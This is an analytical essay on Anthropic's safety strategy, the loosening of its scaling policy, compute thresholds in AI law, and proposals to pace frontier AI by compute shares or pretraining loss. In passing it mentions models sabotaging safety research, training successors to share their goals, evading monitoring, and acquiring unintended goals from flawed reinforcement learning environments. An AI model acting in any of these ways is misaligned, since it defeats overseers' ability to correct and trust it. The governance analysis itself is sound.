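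That is only a guess, and Hao's conclusion needs a qualification. DeepMind trained Gopher, which was larger than GPT-3, and then Chinchilla before ChatGPT came out, so rivals did not need a hit product to start scaling. But both models came after GPT-3, so we can't tell from them what DeepMind would have done without it. The falling price of compute probably limits how long the delay could have been, since a run of GPT-3's size became affordable to more companies every year. A delay of several years is plausible, but not one of several decades. The evidence consists of interviews and the order of events, and nobody has a good estimate of how much difference these particular researchers made.

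Another reply is that going slower would have been dangerous. Paul Christiano, who worked with Amodei at OpenAI and later became a trustee of Anthropic, has described the worry about "hardware overhang", which is that if AI research pauses while computers improve, whoever resumes it can scale up very suddenly. He guessed that avoiding this had been worth more than all the extra safety research that slower progress would have allowed. Critics answer that training big models increases demand for chips, which leads manufacturers to make more of them, so the overhang partly returns.

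Anthropic can also cite its decision to hold back the first version of Claude, its main model, which it trained in spring 2022 and used for safety research. It began deploying Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The company probably gave up a commercial lead by waiting, which makes the decision better evidence of restraint than any statement of principle. But ChatGPT set off the AI boom in November 2022, so holding Claude back could have delayed the boom by only some months.

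Some supporters had expected this restraint to continue. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities and generally did not publish research that would, but it did not write that its models would stay behind the frontier. Critics say that its leaders nonetheless gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only second-best models, and that Claude 3 Opus broke this understanding in March 2024. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls raising this with many Anthropic employees, who disputed that the company had broken any such promise. They told him that its policy on pausing was different, and that he should hold the company to that.

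Amodei's main defence is that a careful company at the frontier improves the others, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies soon become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic also points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own, and that California, New York and the European Union have since moved to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks. This timing is some evidence of Anthropic's influence, but not proof. Even *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a pseudonymous critique that calls the strategy deeply flawed, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

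Amodei concedes part of the charge. He writes that a company can do more to push others to improve when it leads, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy overall. Checking this would require comparing the harm from faster progress with the benefit from better practices, and no one has yet measured either convincingly.

### The promise to pause

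In its core views, Anthropic planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if safety standards could be met. It did this in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If tests showed that a model had reached a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to apply the next level's safeguards. Anthropic (2023) aimed the policy at catastrophes directly caused by AI, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. When Anthropic announced the policy, it acknowledged an implicit requirement to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic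 harm without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic had begun to loosen other parts of the policy by then. In 2023 it had promised to write the ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3. In March 2025 it dropped a general commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. That May it activated ASL-3 for the first time and narrowed the level's security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, arguing that these did not much affect the risks in question. When it rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, ASL-4 was still largely undefined.

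The 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* removed the unconditional commitment. The policy now separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations "unilaterally". It reasons that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

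Two promises to delay remain, both for "highly capable" models, meaning those that can either replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress in a way that seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic will delay if it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This delay lasts until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety, it will delay until it can match them. In other cases it says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

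The definition may soon matter, because METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly thanks to AI, would put the company near the threshold. However, the policy compares progress with the fastest sustained rate achieved without much help from AI, which is harder to beat than the historical rate. The promise for a company in the lead would also apply only if Anthropic were ahead, and CA23 expects its lead to end up being less than a month.

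Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Safeguards at the higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone, since the research organisation RAND considers the strongest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible". Governments had acted slowly. And the tests had not produced the clear warnings Anthropic had hoped to use to persuade others. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial took so long that stronger models were available by the time it finished.

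This last problem weakens the plan for the pessimistic scenario of 2023, in which Anthropic was supposed to sound the alarm. The company can build the frontier models that it said were needed to produce the evidence, and still have no evidence that persuades anyone. Its argument against pausing alone also has no obvious stopping point, because it justifies continuing as long as some competitor is less careful, however dangerous the models become. The argument may still be right, since a pause by one company may achieve little. But a main safeguard against Anthropic's own part in the race now depends largely on what its competitors do.

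Outsiders had read the old policy as a promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, summarises it as including a commitment to pause, and the LessWrong post on the new version concedes that Anthropic was responsible for people's impression that it had bound itself. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many people who followed the matter closely concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments. The new version did add some accountability by requiring Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and to publicly grade its progress on non-binding safety goals.

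The criticism grew louder in November 2026, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, led the statement and that more than 1,000 people signed it. The signatories include Nate Soares of MIRI, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, best known for arguing that AI should advance faster, so they are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead. Irving, whose memo had once encouraged DeepMind to scale, also signed.

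Less than two weeks later, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, and might extend the delay if it had not made enough progress by January. Amodei, who by then was calling for the whole industry to slow down, said that no safety incident had prompted the decision. The company's shares rose by about 7%, which suggests that investors did not see the delay as a serious loss in the race.

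## Regulating AI by the compute used to train it

Anthropic argued against pausing on its own because less careful rivals would carry on, but that argument does not apply to a law that binds every developer. Such a law has to specify which models it covers, and nobody knows how dangerous a model is until somebody has built and tested it. The scaling laws suggested a way around this. If more training compute predictably lowers a model's error, and lower error tends to bring more ability, then a regulator who knows how much compute a developer plans to use can roughly estimate the model's capability in advance. The law can then set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply.

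### The case for counting operations

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defended the idea for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford. A developer can easily calculate training compute, and can estimate it before training starts. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the developer's code or data. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares universities and small firms. A developer that evades the threshold by using less compute usually ends up with a weaker model, which is an outcome the regulator would want.

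Girish Sastry, Heim and colleagues added reasons based on hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). People can easily copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips in buildings that draw a lot of power. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments can also block sales to particular buyers.

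One Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip from 2020, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, one chip would take about 10,000 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the highest threshold in use. Finishing in 100 days would take about 37,000 chips at full speed, and in practice two or three times as many, because chips run well below full speed during training.

### The thresholds in law

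President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first prominent threshold, at 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers training or planning to train a model with more compute than this had to notify the government, describe how they protected the model from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the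 power to enforce them a year later.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, returned to a threshold of 10²⁶ and counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it. Developers above the threshold must publish information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach, and Illinois has since adopted its own frontier AI law.

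Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would go from the 10²⁵ threshold to the 10²⁶ threshold in about 20 months.

### Where compute misleads

Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, criticized the whole idea of regulating AI by training compute in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models keep outperforming larger ones from a year or two earlier, so a fixed compute threshold soon picks out the wrong models.

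Heim and Koessler replied that she had misunderstood what thresholds are for. They agree that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They want to use it only as a first filter, to identify the models a regulator should look at. The safeguards a developer needs would then depend on evaluations of its model.

This is a good reply to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because a false alarm leads only to some paperwork and testing. But if the filter misses a dangerous model, nobody may run the tests that would reveal the danger. Algorithmic progress alone makes such misses likely if the threshold is fixed. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2023 would take less than 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below even the EU's threshold.

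Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team argued in a 2025 analysis that lowering the threshold periodically probably won't be enough to keep up, because the effect of compute now varies greatly with how developers use it. When the EU drafted its law, pretraining took 90–99% of training compute. Reasoning training then produced much larger gains with much less compute.

Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-4o and o1-high, which is OpenAI's reasoning model o1 set to think for longer. GPT-4o correctly answers 48% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and o1-high answers 77%. On a set of hard competition mathematics problems, the score rises from 50% to 95%. Training o1 to reason probably took less than 10% of the compute OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-4o.

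If a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then adds 10% for reasoning training, the total is 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is still below a threshold of 10²⁶, although the model has become far more capable. Under the 2020 scaling law, using the same 10% for more pretraining would cut the loss by only about half a percent.

The comparison is imperfect. OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1-high from GPT-4o, and the compute figure is an estimate. Some of the gain also comes from letting o1-high work longer on each question, which is a further problem for thresholds because training compute doesn't include inference compute.

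Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, because the later stages usually took around 1% as much compute and no scaling law covered them. But they also cited estimates that these stages could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The release of o1 made their recommendation look bad, and the EU and California were wise to count the later stages too. However, simply adding up the compute from every stage still treats every operation as equally useful.

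A model's training compute total may leave out some of the compute used to produce it. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", and regulators typically count only the student's training. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance for about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Developers also use models to write training data. For Microsoft's phi-4, this took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. The EU would count the compute used to generate this data, but the Biden order would not have. Reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, can also use a lot of compute.

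Developers can also make a finished model more capable without further training. Claude Code, for example, gives Anthropic's Claude access to files and programming tools, which makes it much better at writing software.

In January 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing laws around pretraining just as companies turned to other methods. Epoch AI expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing among the developers that use the most compute. It does not conclude that compute thresholds are useless, but suggests combining them with capability tests, or regulating whole companies instead of individual models.

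### The dispute over 10²⁵

In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft treated models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, asked on X whether that was still the frontier. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but expected the bill to eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

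Sacks returned to the subject on November 30. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, and that the leading models had used around 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

Four days later Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who had worked on the 2020 scaling laws, revealed that this figure was far too high for his company. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had overestimated the compute because algorithmic progress was faster than they assumed.

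If McCandlish is right, a threshold of 10²⁵ is much closer to the frontier than Sacks suggested. His figure is a bigger problem for California, whose higher threshold would miss most of these Claude models. If even one of its models crossed that threshold, Anthropic would still have the duties that apply to a developer, but the duties tied to each frontier model would not cover the models below it. How serious this is depends partly on whether McCandlish's figure includes the compute Anthropic used to generate training data or to train any teacher models.

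Sacks is right that a fixed threshold reaches more companies as compute gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler had noted in 2024 that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while cheaper compute is a reason to raise it so that the burden does not fall on small firms. A revenue test like California's helps protect small firms, but it could exempt a well-funded laboratory that has built a dangerous model and not yet sold anything.

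Safety advocates were angry about the draft for different reasons. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. He argued that the draft might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release.

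Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legal language and left out some newer ideas. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that this reply missed the point, because a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it wants. Anthropic agreed to revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

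### From thresholds to pacing

The draft left out some newer ideas, including pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI without stopping it. A threshold like the EU's makes developers take precautions, but it doesn't limit how fast the next model arrives. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing. Amodei (2026) took up the call that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that capabilities had to improve more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

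In November Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The legislation would let the government block risky training. After training a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

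The waiting period targets the feedback loop in Davidson's forecasts, in which AI speeds up AI research. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had suggested a much longer delay, perhaps nine months, to give people more time before a model could sabotage safety research or train its successor to share its goals.

Their proposal also set minimum shares of compute for certain uses. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results it publishes, leaving at most 5% for private work on better models. Because competitors could read the published research, a company would have little reason to pass off a valuable advance as safety work, so auditors would not have to judge what counts as safety research.

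Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, turned this into a more detailed plan to limit the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% then goes to serving customers. The company logs every job its chips run, converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, and sorts the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. It might publish the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects it classed as non-capabilities work. An outside auditor checks the results.

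This approach avoids much of the trouble with thresholds. Distillation, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all count as capabilities research, so nobody has to work out how much each contributed to a particular model. Someone must still decide which projects improve capabilities, and Dean and Larsen admit they have no crisp definition. They also count safety research that makes models more capable, which closes a loophole but may discourage useful safety work. A company could also mislabel projects or use undeclared chips, and they do not think the basic version of their audit could withstand a determined cheater.

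A limit set as a share of total compute also allows more research compute as the total grows. If a company's total compute grows 2.5 times a year, then after about 16 months, 20% of it will be more than 66% of the starting total. Keeping research compute down for longer would require tightening the limit. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* takes a first step by publishing a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, but it does not commit the company to any limit.

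### A limit on prediction error

Scaling laws relate the compute used to train a model to how well it predicts text. In OpenAI's proposal, Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text after pretraining, instead of limiting compute. The advantage over a compute threshold is that perplexity reflects better algorithms, which can produce a stronger predictor from the same number of operations.

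Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough, for instance by finding a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects further transformative capabilities when the loss on OpenAI's private code reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

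That range may be close. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76, where models began to resolve open problems, to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with nearly three years at the old one.

Comparing different companies' models by their loss per token is difficult because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their models score 1.0 and 0.77 per token. That difference is as large as OpenAI's entire improvement from GPT-3.5's loss to 0.76. Davidmanheim says Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, so comparing loss per token would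 make its models look closer to any limit. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove most of this problem.

Deliberate cheating is more worrying. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine an extremely capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would spot this trick at once but might miss a subtler one. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms that the limit stopped them from using, so capabilities could jump if the limit failed. They still support the proposal because even a flawed limit would provide more time and could be improved.

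Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but he thinks loss is a poor basis for a limit because it misses reinforcement learning. Faisal gives his figures for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
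| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's models also differed in capability at nearly identical losses, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that a low loss usually guarantees a minimum level of ability, but that a model with a higher loss can still be more capable.

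He also thinks a company could make its loss look worse with almost no harm to the model. And a limit on pretraining alone might push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to give models unintended goals. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

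Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against using loss alone. But Pachocki had proposed perplexity "and other measurements" and had listed progress outside pretraining as a weakness of his proposal, so the two disagree less than their exchange makes it seem. Kaplan would also measure the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

These measures are closer to what people fear, but regulators can test the first two only on a trained model, so relying on them would give up much of the advance warning that made compute attractive. Loss preserves some of that warning because developers can forecast it from smaller runs. The third measure depends on what happens inside a company, and Kaplan proposes that embedded outside auditors verify the figures.
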